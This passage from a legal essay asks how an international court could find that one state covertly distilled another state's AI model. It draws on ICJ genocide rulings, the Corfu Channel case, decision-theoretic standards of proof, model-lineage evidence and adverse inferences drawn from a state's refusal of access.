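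The other votes are instructive for anyone planning a case like A's:

| Finding against Myanmar | Vote |
|---|---|
| It committed genocide | 9–6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined its forces | 9–6 |
| It failed to punish those responsible | 11–4 |
| It failed to pass the laws that the Genocide Convention requires | 14–1 |

The majority grew as the allegations became less grave and easier to check. Anyone can look up whether a state has passed a law. The claim about prevention gained no extra votes, perhaps because judges who saw no genocide also saw nothing to prevent. If the imaginary treaty required B to pass a law against covert derivation and B hadn't done so, A might win on that point even if the judges could not agree on anything else.

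The six dissenters, including Judges Tomka and Abraham, who had sat in both earlier genocide cases, had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought the evidence did not conclusively establish genocide, because it could also reasonably be explained by an intention to displace the Rohingya or to punish them collectively. Writing on the day of the judgment in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Milanovic summarises their main accusation, which is that the majority kept the wording of the old standard but took a much more flexible approach to the evidence. In his longer analysis for EJIL: Talk!, he sees some truth in this description but considers what the majority did legitimate on the whole. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are less happy with the result because they think it makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic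 cleansing and crimes against humanity.

Disagreements blamed on the standard of proof can be about something else. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, complains that the debate conflates the standard of proof, the rule for inferring intent from conduct, and the meaning of "intent". Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, finds that the judges in the Myanmar case agreed on the rule for inferring intent but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Judges can likewise agree that evidence must be "fully conclusive" and still disagree about whether it is. So A should worry at least as much about how the judges will read its evidence as about which phrase they will use for the standard.

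The Court also looked at the standards that other investigators had used. A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar had based its findings on "reasonable grounds to believe". EJIL: Talk! reports that the judges treated this lower threshold as a reason for some caution, although they found the mission's methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected its evidence with the criminal standard in mind. By analogy, if a government AI institute reported "reasonable grounds" to think that N derives from M, the report would be useful to A, but the judges would not simply adopt its conclusion. If the institute expects its work to be used in court, it should apply the stricter standard from the start and keep records that let others check what it did.

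### Is covert derivation exceptionally grave?

No court has had to answer this. B would probably insist that the accusation was very serious, because the most serious accusations require the highest standard of proof. A might have spent a year calling the copying an outrage, but to get a lower standard it would probably have to tell the judges that the copying was a fairly ordinary breach of a treaty.

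A has decent arguments against the stricter standard. The best-known charges that the ICJ has treated as exceptionally grave involved deaths. They include genocide and, in the Corfu Channel case, the claim that Albania had colluded in laying mines that killed British sailors. If B's company distilled M, a company in A lost some of its lead and revenue, which looks more like Pulp Mills than Srebrenica. A standard designed for mass murder would also make a treaty on model derivation close to unenforceable, since most of the evidence is on the other side's servers.

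B could reply that the Court has never confined the standard to genocide, as EJIL: Talk! points out. EJIL: Talk! also expects the standard to apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity. If the reason for the standard is stigma, as the passages Bills discusses suggest, B can argue that it should apply here too. A finding that a government secretly organised the theft of another country's most closely guarded technology, and then lied about it to a court, would do lasting damage to that government's reputation. It might also be the legal basis for sanctions on B's whole AI industry.

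For an ordinary commercial model, A's position looks stronger. Stigma alone can't justify requiring fully conclusive evidence, because every state that loses a case about bad faith suffers some stigma, and the Court doesn't require such evidence in all of those cases. A would probably face something like the second-highest standard, a high level of certainty appropriate to the charge. That is still demanding, and judges who had just heard that a ministry ran the operation might apply a stricter standard without saying so.

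Suppose M is dangerous, for example because it can help people design pathogens, and that A restricted it for this reason. The charge is then graver, so under the Court's usual reasoning A would need stronger proof. But missing a real violation would also be especially harmful, and the ICJ gives that much less weight, at least openly, than the seriousness of the accusation for the accused. A treaty on dangerous models could address this by specifying standards of proof, such as "more likely than not" for a decision to inspect and "clear and convincing evidence" for a finding of breach.

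If A alleges only that B failed to prevent the company from deriving N, the standard drops a level, by analogy with paragraph 210 of the Bosnian judgment, but probably not for every part of the claim. In 2007 the Court held that a state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens (para. 431), and it required fully conclusive proof of the genocide at Srebrenica even though the killers did not belong to Serbia. The lower standard covered only what Serbia knew and what it could have done. By the same reasoning, if covert derivation did count as exceptionally grave, A would still need fully conclusive evidence that N came from M, and the lower standard would apply only to B's negligence. This conclusion is tentative because, according to EJIL: Talk!, the duty to prevent is the one point on which the 2026 judgment clearly departs from the older cases.

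A treaty duty to review large training runs would avoid the difficulty. B would breach that duty by skipping a review, whatever N turned out to be, and the breach would not count as exceptionally grave.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Decision theory offers a way to work out how certain a court should be. A court can err by finding against B when B is innocent (a false finding) or by clearing B when B is guilty (a missed violation). Let $C_F$ be the harm from a false finding, $C_M$ the harm from a missed violation, and $p$ the probability, on all the evidence, that A's accusation is true.

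If the court finds against B, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_F$. If it clears B, it is wrong with probability $p$, and the expected cost is $p\,C_M$. Finding against B is the cheaper choice when

$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M$

which rearranges to

$p > \dfrac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the probability threshold for finding a violation is 0.5, or "more likely than not". If a false finding is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 9/(9+1), or 0.9. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

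The figures below are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on what the court is being asked to do.

| Decision | Cost of a false finding | Cost of a missed violation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that B's ministry had a commercial model copied | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| The same, but the model could help someone make a pathogen | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| The same dangerous model, and the finding would trigger crippling sanctions | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
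| Send a neutral expert to look at N's weights | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The second and third rows show that a model's danger affects the threshold in two opposing ways. It makes a missed violation worse, which lowers the threshold. It also tends to make the punishment heavier, which makes a ruling against an innocent state worse and raises the threshold, so danger alone does not settle the argument. A and B could agree on every fact about M and still disagree about the standard, because they disagree about how bad each error would be.

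The last row is probably the most useful in practice. An inspection that finds nothing causes B some embarrassment and perhaps puts its company's secrets at some risk, while not inspecting might leave a real violation in place for years. So a compliance body could reasonably order an inspection on evidence far too weak for a condemnation. Similarly, national legal systems let the police search a house on less evidence than a jury needs to convict its owner.

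The formula works only if $p$ covers everything A must prove. Suppose the judges are 95 percent sure of each of three facts: that N derives from M, that a ministry directed the company, and that the officials knew M was a controlled model. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.95^3$, or about 0.86, so each fact clears a threshold of 0.9 but the accusation as a whole does not. Courts usually apply the standard to each fact separately, so they would tend to find for A here, while a court that followed the formula would not. In real cases the facts are rarely independent. Evidence that a ministry ordered the copying would also make it more likely that copying took place, so the chance that all three are true would often be higher than 0.86.

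### Why courts do not state numbers

International courts don't publish numerical thresholds such as 0.9. One reason is that they would then have to say how bad each kind of error is. If the ICJ announced 0.9, it would in effect declare that wrongly condemning a state is nine times as bad as wrongly clearing one. The Gambia, which brought the case accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, would probably have objected to that ratio, as would the Rohingya.

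A number would also suggest a precision that the evidence doesn't have. A judge who reads witness statements, satellite photographs and a UN report can say whether they are convincing, but would struggle to say whether they make a claim 88 or 93 percent likely. When the American judge Jack Weinstein asked colleagues on a federal court in New York in 1978 what probability they attached to "beyond a reasonable doubt", the answers ran from 76 to 95 percent, and one judge could not give a figure. Those judges worked in the same legal system, whereas the ICJ's fifteen judges come from all over the world, and many of them trained in countries where the standard is whether the judge is personally convinced.

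Vague wording helps such a bench agree and makes judgments easier to write. Judges with private thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 can both sign a paragraph that requires "fully conclusive" evidence, and their difference shows only when they vote. But the vagueness also makes it harder for the next applicant to learn from the judgment, which is roughly what Higgins objected to in 2003.

Numbers could still be useful for things that people can measure. A treaty might bar courts from relying on a lineage test unless it wrongly links fewer than one in ten thousand pairs of unrelated models. Experts could check this by running the test on models whose history they know. The judges would then decide as usual, without a numerical threshold, whether all the evidence, including the test result, had convinced them that N came from M.

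## Proof by inference when the evidence is abroad

State A will struggle to meet any standard of proof with direct evidence, because the training records, the engineers and the officials are in State B. Britain had the same difficulty in 1946, after mines badly damaged two of its destroyers in Albanian waters. It could examine the mines but not Albania's files. The International Court of Justice decided the dispute in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), which is still the leading authority on using inference to prove what happened inside another state.

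### The minefield

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from the Greek port of Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The Royal Navy had swept this channel in 1944 and checked it twice in early 1945 without finding a mine. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. The *Volage* took the damaged ship in tow and hit another. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of the German GY type in the same channel.

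Britain first had to show that mines from this field had hit the ships. Albania suggested that the ships had hit floating mines from older minefields or magnetic mines, or that somebody had laid the field after 22 October. Three naval experts appointed by the Court, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, concluded from the damage that neither a floating mine nor a mine lying on the seabed could have caused it. A later minefield was consistent with the damage, but Albania had no evidence for one. It would also have required two other mines of similar power to survive three sweeps and then hit two ships, close together, on the same day. The Court found this "too improbable to be accepted" (p. 14).

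It was harder to prove who had laid the mines. Albania had no navy, and Britain offered no evidence for its claim that Albania had laid them, though it never withdrew the claim. Britain concentrated on Albania's ally Yugoslavia. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Šibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and came back a few days after the explosions.

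The Court sent two of its experts to Šibenik to check this. It then held that even if Kovacic was telling the truth, what he had seen himself did not prove that those ships had laid those mines off Saranda. The Court gave little weight to the rest of his story, which he had heard from other people. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring state with GY mines and had signed a treaty of friendship with Albania that July. The Court replied that nobody had proved Yugoslavia had any GY mines, and that an alliance does not show that the allies committed a crime together. It concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown" (p. 17).

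By analogy, A would need to show more than that the company in B had a motive, enough computing power and contacts in a ministry. A's equivalent of Kovacic might be an engineer who left the company after seeing a large file of M's answers arrive on its servers. If the engineer never saw what the company trained N on, the judges could believe the whole account and still not find that N derives from M.

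### What Albania must have known

Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court would not infer that knowledge merely from Albania's control of its waters and, as Judge Yusuf later stressed, did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But it recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, so the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence" (p. 18).

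This gave Britain more freedom in the evidence it could use, but it did not lower the standard of proof. Britain still had to prove Albania's knowledge, and its inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". The Court considered indirect evidence especially strong when several facts fit together and lead to a single conclusion, and in this case it relied on two sets of facts.

The first set of facts concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had guarded the strait closely since May 1946, when a coastal battery fired on two British cruisers, and it insisted in diplomatic notes that foreign ships ask permission to pass. An officer who had commanded the coastal defences in the days before the explosions testified that he had orders for the look-out posts to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep, Albania complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but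 not about the minefield, which seriously violated its sovereignty if laid without its permission. Greece set up an inquiry into the explosions at once, but Albania never did. The Court thought this conduct was hard to reconcile with ignorance of the mines, but understandable if Albania knew about them and wanted to keep the details secret.

The second set of facts concerned what the look-outs could see. The experts estimated that laying the mines took between two and two and a half hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. When their first report seemed inconclusive, the Court sent them to Saranda to run a test. On a moonless night in January 1949, they watched from St. George's Monastery, where Albania had a look-out post, as a blacked-out motor ship went past. The ship was hard to spot because it was 27 metres long, low in the water and had no bridge or funnel. The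 observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away. The experts considered it "indisputable" that look-outs keeping a normal watch in normal weather must have noticed the minelaying.

The Court concluded that Albania had known of the minelaying. It did not need to determine exactly when Albania found out, because there would have been time to warn the British ships even if the mines had been laid on the last possible night. The coastguards reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania gave no warning, and the Court held it responsible by eleven votes to five.

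The Court applied the requirement of "no room for reasonable doubt" less strictly than it sounds. Judge Zoričić, who disagreed with the finding, pointed out that the Court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather that night. The experts had assumed three look-out posts, but Britain had not proved that the most important one, at Denta Point, existed. Look-outs at the other two might have seen ships pass without realising that they were laying mines. Zoričić also thought it risky to infer guilt from the conduct of a new government with no diplomatic experience. These objections are reasonable, and the majority answered them only in part, by disregarding Denta Point and relying on the other two posts. Apparently it was enough that each alternative looked unlikely and that two different kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

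### Evidence from an unlawful operation

Britain had obtained the mines illegally. The Royal Navy swept Albania's territorial waters on 12 and 13 November, although Albania had refused to let anyone do so without its consent. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before the minelayers or the Albanians removed it. The Court rejected this defence because, in practice, only the most powerful states could use a right to enter another country to collect evidence, and such a right "might easily lead to perverting the administration of international justice itself" (p. 35). It treated Albania's failure to investigate the explosions as a mitigating factor but not a justification, and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

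The Court still used the mines as evidence. The first step of Britain's case was to link the explosions to the minefield, which depended on the type and position of the mines found in the sweep. The judgment does not discuss whether the Court should have excluded this evidence. Britain's only penalty was the declaration that it had broken the law.

Suppose A's intelligence service breaks into the company's servers and copies N's weights and training logs. Corfu Channel suggests that a court could condemn the break-in and still examine the files. But the case does not establish that courts must admit stolen evidence. The judges in 1949 never explained why they relied on the mines as evidence, and a later court could give more weight to the Court's warning about powerful states. If the only penalty is a declaration that the break-in was unlawful, a state with good hackers may decide to break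 in anyway. The drafters of a model treaty could change that by barring evidence from intrusions, or by giving inspectors enough access that nobody needs to break in.

Stolen files are also much harder to authenticate than the mines were. A French naval officer attended the sweep on 13 November as an observer. A hack would have no neutral witness, and B would probably say that A had forged the files.

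Experts could check the copied weights fairly well by running them and comparing the results with N's public service. If the service gives the probabilities behind its answers, and the two sets agree to several decimal places, the copy is almost certainly genuine. Similar answers would not be enough, because A could have made a fake N by training a copy of M to imitate the real one. A lineage test would then correctly show that the fake descends from M. Training logs are much easier to forge, and A could offer no comparable test for them, so a court would have good reason to rely little on them unless other evidence confirmed them.

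### The "only reasonable inference" test

In the genocide cases the hidden fact was what a state's forces intended. *Intervening to Make an Inference* (2026) traces the Court's test to the Bosnian judgment of 2007. Under that test, a pattern of conduct used to prove a plan to destroy a group must be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent". In the Croatian case in 2015 the Court added that the inference must be reasonable, so genocidal intent now has to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the pattern. Without this addition, an applicant would have to exclude every innocent explanation a determined lawyer could invent, which would be impossible.

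An applicant can avoid the test by proving the plan directly, since the Court, as Martin notes, also accepts a convincingly demonstrated general plan. For A, a leaked ministry order to distil M would be such proof. Without such an order, A has to argue from a pattern of conduct, as The Gambia did against Myanmar.

The ICJ built that pattern over about fifty paragraphs before applying the test. It considered official discrimination and hate speech against the Rohingya, the choice of Rohingya villages as targets, sexual violence and attacks on children, and the scale and organisation of the operations. It discussed the test in paragraphs 438–443 and competing explanations in paragraphs 444–468.

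The Court rejected Myanmar's explanation that it was fighting insurgents. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court found many features of the operations "inconsistent" with that intent (paras. 444, 453). Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) cites the killing of babies and infants as an example of conduct that fighting insurgents could not justify. Marko Milanovic, writing for EJIL: Talk!, adds that the vast majority of the soldiers' killings and other violent acts were against people already in their power, so the confusion of battle could hardly explain them.

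The Court accepted that an army can fight insurgents and intend to destroy a group at the same time. Klamberg writes that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but that the state may have had other intents as well. A second motive therefore helps the accused state only if it makes genocidal intent doubtful. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for checking whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

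It is less clear who has to propose alternative explanations. Myanmar argued in an earlier proceeding that its forces might have meant to deport the Rohingya rather than destroy them. Before the 2026 hearings, it seemed to be switching to a counter-terrorism explanation, and a Just Security article said the change might be decisive. But the dissenting judges still considered forced displacement a reasonable explanation. A should therefore prepare for explanations that B never mentions, because some judges may think of them.

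Before the judgment, most critics said the Court applied the test too strictly. *Intervening to Make an Inference* reports that many states had intervened in the Court's three pending genocide cases to argue for a less restrictive approach. Their argument had merit because, according to Justice in Conflict, other motives almost always accompany genocidal violence. If any such motive counts as a rival explanation, hardly any state will be found responsible under the test.

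The dissenters and some critics, including Cohen and Shany, now think the Court has become too lenient. Their criticism is strongest where genocide and ethnic cleansing would involve the same conduct. Burning a village is consistent with an intent to expel its people or to kill them, so the burning alone cannot establish which was intended. Killing captives is much harder to explain as a way of expelling them.

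No court has decided whether this test applies to model derivation. The ICJ developed it for genocidal intent, and a tribunal might accept a weaker inference for a less serious charge. But B would offer other explanations, and A would have to address them under any standard.

### Why else might N resemble M?

If A's experts show that N's answers closely resemble M's, B could offer at least five explanations that involve no breach by B, including several at once.

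The simplest alternative explanation for similarities between M and N is that both companies trained on much of the same web text, which is plausible for almost any pair of large models. To exclude it, A needs a similarity that shared text could not produce, such as the trace of M's random training order that Kuditipudi and colleagues test for. A planted error could also provide one. Mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets so they could recognise copies of their maps. M's developer could likewise insert invented details into M's answers to suspicious accounts and see whether N repeats them.

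B might say that the company picked up M's answers by accident, from web pages where people had posted them. Planted details would still help A if searches of web archives showed that nobody had published them. A could also use its developer's logs. Suppose they show that accounts traced to the company sent M a million prompts. Experts could test N on a sample of these prompts and on similar ones that the accounts never sent. If N's answers follow M's closely on the first group but not on the second, accidental scraping is a poor explanation. Finding no such difference would not clear the company, because a student model that learned a great deal from M might imitate it on every kind of prompt.

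Similar weights could also come from a common open ancestor, since many developers start from a model that someone else has published. A may be able to rule this out with evidence from its own side, if M's developer can prove that it trained M from random weights. If M did start from an open model, experts would have to compare all three models and look for features that M acquired after it split from that ancestor. They would also have to check whether somebody had leaked M or published a derivative of it, since the company might then have built on M without knowing.

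B could instead admit the derivation and produce a licence. A could then check its developer's register of licences and look at how the company got access. A customer with permission has little reason to query M from hundreds of accounts under false names. Companies sometimes hide ordinary purchases from competitors, though, so secrecy would support A's case without proving it.

A will find it hardest to exclude the explanation that the company copied M without anyone in the government knowing. Comparing the models cannot show whether officials knew, so A would need evidence about the officials themselves, such as an instruction, minutes of a meeting, or a decision to give the project time on a state-owned supercomputer.

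Several of these explanations could be true even if the company did distil M. For example, N may have learned from the same web pages as M and also from M's answers. Klamberg's point about mixed motives therefore applies here too. Proof that the two models shared training data helps B only if shared data could account for all of A's evidence.

B's position also weakens as it needs more explanations. Shared data might explain the similar style, a web page that no archive kept might explain the planted errors, and another customer might have sent the suspicious queries. Each explanation is possible, but the combination begins to look as implausible as Albania's theory of the later minefield, provided that A's three pieces of evidence are independent and not results of the same mistake.

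### Territory and software

The inference against Albania worked because minelaying is slow and noisy, and in this case it took place close to shore, within sight of coastguards. Covert derivation is much harder for a government to notice. B's officials can find out how much electricity a data centre uses, but a training run on M's answers uses no more than a run on other text of the same length. The company's queries to M look like ordinary encrypted web traffic. The company may also have rented computers in a third country, in which case B does not control the place where the training happened.

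Regulation might replace the coastal watch. If B required developers to register large models and describe their training data before release, its officials had a chance to notice something wrong. A court could adapt the Saranda experiment to test this. Experts would prepare the paperwork that a company distilling M would have had to file, mix it with honest filings and see whether trained reviewers could spot it. If they usually did, B's claim of ignorance would be harder to believe.

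This reasoning gives states an incentive not to supervise their AI companies closely. Albania's vigilance was a large part of the case against it, and knowledge would likewise be easier to prove against a state that supervises its companies closely than against one that ignores them. A treaty could remove this incentive by making supervision compulsory, so that failing to supervise would itself be a breach.

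B's behaviour after the accusation could also count against it. If B condemned A for spreading lies but never asked the company where N's training data came from, it would be acting much as Albania did when it protested about the minesweepers and ignored the mines. But Zoričić's caution applies here too, because many governments have only recently set up offices to regulate AI, and a slow or clumsy response may reflect inexperience.

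A also has a weaker case than Britain had for leniency on proof. The Court was lenient because Albania's control of its territory kept Britain from obtaining direct proof. But M's developer has its own query logs and training records, and anyone can query N. The judges could fairly be lenient about missing evidence of what happened inside the company or the ministry, but much less lenient about gaps in records that A's own developer should have kept.

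Writers on cyber operations, who have argued about similar problems for years, broadly agree that location alone is not enough to attribute an operation to a state. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty governments, including the American, Chinese and Russian ones, said that an operation's origin in a state's territory may be insufficient in itself for attribution.

What a state has to know is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, holds that a state can breach its duty of diligence if it should have known that someone was using its territory to cause serious harm. But it rejects a general duty to monitor networks in advance, and several governments doubt that the duty of diligence binds them in cyberspace. On the *Manual*'s approach, A could argue that B should have noticed what the company was doing, but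 not that B should have been searching every data centre.

A's case is easier than the cyber cases in one respect: N's developer puts its name on the product, so A knows whom to ask about. Hackers route their attacks through computers in other countries, and investigators may spend months establishing where an operation began. Before going to court, A can send B a diplomatic note with its evidence and request an investigation. If B then did nothing while the company went on training new models on M's answers, B could hardly claim that it had not been told, although the note would not prove that N derives from M or that B knew earlier.

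## When the accused state refuses access

If A's case reaches the ICJ, B may send lawyers to The Hague but refuse to let anyone see N's weights or training records. The judges could then draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence or access. The ICJ has been very reluctant to do this, though WTO panels and some arbitrators have been more willing.

### What the Court can demand

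Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court call for documents or explanations and formally note a refusal. Tomka and Proulx describe two related powers. Article 62 of the Court's Rules lets the judges ask for evidence at any time, and Article 50 of the Statute lets them entrust an inquiry to any person or organisation they choose. They could ask B for N's training logs, for example, or appoint three computer scientists to examine N.

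None of these provisions carries a penalty. The Court cannot fine B or send anyone to search a data centre. Under Article 44, it must go through a state's government to collect evidence on that state's territory. The naval experts who watched for the darkened ship at Saranda in 1949 were there because Albania let them in. The Statute also doesn't explain what the formal note is for, and it neither mentions adverse inferences nor rules them out.

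If B boycotts the case altogether, Article 53 lets A ask for judgment in its favour, but the judges must still satisfy themselves that A's claim is well founded. When Iran stayed away from the case over the American hostages in Tehran, the Court relied in 1980 on American evidence and on consistent public statements and news reports. After the United States walked out of the Nicaragua case in 1985, the Court said that an absent party must not profit from its absence, but it did not treat the absence as an admission. The United States lost most of the case, but the Court did not attribute the contras' conduct to it.

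Emergency orders are stronger than requests under Article 49, because the Court held in *LaGrand* (2001) that such orders are binding. According to Burma Campaign UK's *International Court of Justice*, the order that The Gambia obtained in 2020 also required Myanmar to report regularly on its compliance. The Court examined that compliance in a separate part of its 2026 judgment (paras. 627–645). If A obtained a similar order and B let the company wipe its logs, A could complain of the wiping as a separate breach, even if nobody ever learned what the logs contained.

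### Naval orders and defence minutes

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania made its own claim that Britain had violated its sovereignty by sending four warships through the strait on a hostile mission. The commander of the *Volage* had reported that his crew studied the Albanian defences at close range, and his report referred to naval orders called XCU. The Court invoked Article 49 to request the orders. Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

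The Court held that it could not draw from this refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise" (p. 32). The ships' guns had been in their normal peacetime position. The Court thought the crews were justified in studying the defences after the explosions because the commanders had reason to fear that the coastal batteries would fire on them. It found by fourteen votes to two that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty. The historian of international law Anthony Carty later found the orders in British archives and argued in 2004 that they would have damaged Britain's claim of innocent passage.

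Bosnia wanted the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, where the country's top leaders decided military policy. Serbia had blacked out parts of them. The Yugoslavia tribunal had full copies but had agreed to keep those parts confidential. Shortly before the 2006 hearings, Bosnia asked the ICJ to call for the full text. Serbia replied that the blacked-out passages were military secrets and that releasing them would harm national security. Bosnia then argued that the judges should draw their own conclusions, or even shift the burden of proof to Serbia.

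The International Court of Justice never called for the documents. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslavia tribunal, and added only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions (para. 206). The Court did not identify any it drew, and Bosnia failed to prove that the massacre at Srebrenica was attributable to Serbia.

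Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented on this point. He thought the documents could reasonably be expected to help answer "the central questions of intent and attributability". He believed the Court should have made Serbia produce them and, if Serbia refused, shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely, as in Corfu Channel. Ahmed Mahiou, the judge whom Bosnia had appointed, also criticised the Court for not seeking the documents. In April 2007 the *New York Times* reported that lawyers in The Hague and Belgrade thought the outcome might have been different if the judges had pressed for the archive.

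Al-Khasawneh's criticism is persuasive that the Court should have asked for the documents. Bosnia had plenty of evidence about the killings, but minutes of what leaders said in private are hard to replace. It is less clear that the burden should have shifted. The withheld passages could have contained other embarrassing secrets, and genocide is a grave charge. The Court could have asked for the text first and decided later what a refusal meant.

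A's lawyers should therefore get the Court to make a specific request to B early, such as for the list of N's training data. If B refuses, the refusal is on the record. If A merely complains that B has been secretive, the Court may answer that A has plenty of other material, as it told Bosnia.

### Myanmar's non-co-operation

Myanmar refused to let the UN fact-finding mission into the country, so the mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses elsewhere and studied satellite images. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that at the hearing of 27 January 2026, The Gambia accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing.

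The ICJ addressed Myanmar's non-co-operation in paragraphs 128–131 of its judgment, at the end of its discussion of how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It dealt with the burden of proof in a separate, much earlier paragraph. It also gave non-co-operation no heading among the factors from which it considered inferring genocidal intent (paras. 390–437). The judgment therefore offers little support for arguing that refusing access reverses the burden of proof or can prove a hidden intent by itself.

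The Gambia also needed an inference less than Bosnia did. EJIL: Talk! notes that the Court relied mainly on UN fact-finding and investigative bodies, whereas in the two earlier genocide cases it had worked from the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments. Refugees could describe what soldiers had done to them, and satellite images could show burned villages. By analogy, A should collect everything it can from outside B, such as N's answers and M's query logs, before it asks a court to draw an inference from B's refusal of access.

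If a court accepted an allegation like The Gambia's against B, that would also be worse for B than refusing access. Fear of leaks gives a government a reason to withhold a file, but it is a poor explanation for deleting the only copy after a court has ordered the government to preserve the evidence.

### Tribunals that infer more readily

In the 1990s, Brazil complained to the WTO that Canada was illegally subsidising exports by Bombardier, a Canadian maker of small passenger jets and a rival of Brazil's Embraer. The panel asked Canada for details of a state agency's loan to an American airline that was buying Bombardier jets. Canada refused, saying that the information was commercially confidential and that the panel's procedures for protecting secrets were inadequate. The panel drew no adverse inference, and Brazil appealed.

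In Canada – Aircraft (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body held that members must answer a panel's requests for information promptly and fully, even before the complaining state has made a prima facie case. If the duty began only then, a state that wanted to withhold its files could decide for itself that the case against it was too weak to answer. The Appellate Body also held that panels may draw inferences from a refusal, and it saw this as an ordinary part of finding facts, not as a punishment.

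Brazil still lost on the airline loan. The Appellate Body wrote that it might well have inferred that the missing information would hurt Canada, but the decision belonged to the panel, and Brazil had not shown that the panel had abused its discretion. A year later, in US – Wheat Gluten, the Appellate Body explained that a refusal is an important fact but a panel must consider it with all the others. So a WTO panel clearly may draw the inference but does not have to.

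The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had a stronger practical reason to draw inferences, because many of the American claimants had left Iran in a hurry without their files. The two countries had created the Tribunal in 1981 to settle claims from the Iranian revolution. One American claimant, the insurance company INA, had owned a fifth of an Iranian insurer before Iran nationalised it. The Tribunal ordered Iran to file evidence of the insurer's value. Iran did not comply, so in 1985 the Tribunal drew negative inferences and awarded INA the $285,000 it had claimed.

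Inferring that a government ordered the secret copying of a foreign model would be a much bigger step than inferring that a small shareholding was worth what its owner had recently paid for it. B would have good grounds to say that a practice from commercial claims does not carry over to such a charge. Still, A and B could choose similar rules if they went to arbitration. The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many arbitration agreements adopt, allow a tribunal to infer that a document would hurt the party that withheld it without a satisfactory explanation.

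### When a refusal can count

Jeremy Sharpe (2006), in *Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence*, worked out the usual conditions from the Claims Tribunal's practice. Applied to A and B, they would be:

1. A has produced all the supporting evidence that it can reasonably get.
2. B has the missing evidence, or can get it.
3. The inference is reasonable, fits the other facts, and concerns something that the missing evidence would probably show.
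4. A has made a prima facie case.
5. B knew, or should have known, that it was expected to produce the evidence.

These conditions help explain why the Court drew no adverse inference against Britain in 1949. The judges thought the ships' conduct was consistent with innocent passage, so the inference Albania wanted did not fit the other facts. In the Bosnian case, the Court never called for the minutes, so Serbia could say it had not defied a request.

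B is likely to contest the second condition. N's records belong to the company, and B's government may say that it has no legal power to seize them. If that is true, the judges should be slow to blame the government for the company's silence. But they could ask whether officials tried to get the records, and whether B has taken private companies' data in other investigations. If B can get a bank's records within a week in a tax case, it will have trouble explaining why it can't ask an AI developer for a list of datasets.

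The third condition limits what A can gain from a refusal. If B withholds N's training data, a court might infer that the data included M's answers, but it should not infer that a minister knew about them, because a list of training files would not normally show that.

### The arithmetic of a refusal

How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would refuse as well. A likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

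$\text{likelihood ratio} = \dfrac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{derived})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{not derived})}$

Suppose A demands a full copy of N's weights and training records. If N derives from M, B would refuse 95 percent of the time. B would probably refuse 80 percent of the time even if N had nothing to do with M, because a copy of the weights is a copy of the product. A refusal is therefore about 1.2 times as likely (0.95/0.80) if N derives from M than if it doesn't. All the figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often states refuse such requests.

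A judge updates a belief by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. If the judge starts out thinking derivation is 50 percent likely, the odds are 1 to 1. The refusal raises them to about 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54 percent, so it is very weak evidence of derivation.

Suppose a court offers B an inspection in which the weights stay in B and a neutral expert reports only whether N derives from M. An innocent B then has much less reason to refuse. If an innocent B would refuse only 10 percent of the time and a guilty B still 95 percent of the time, the ratio rises to 9.5, and a refusal raises the judge's belief from 50 percent to about 90 percent.

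| Belief in derivation before the refusal | After B refuses to hand over copies | After B refuses a protected inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 51% |
| 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |

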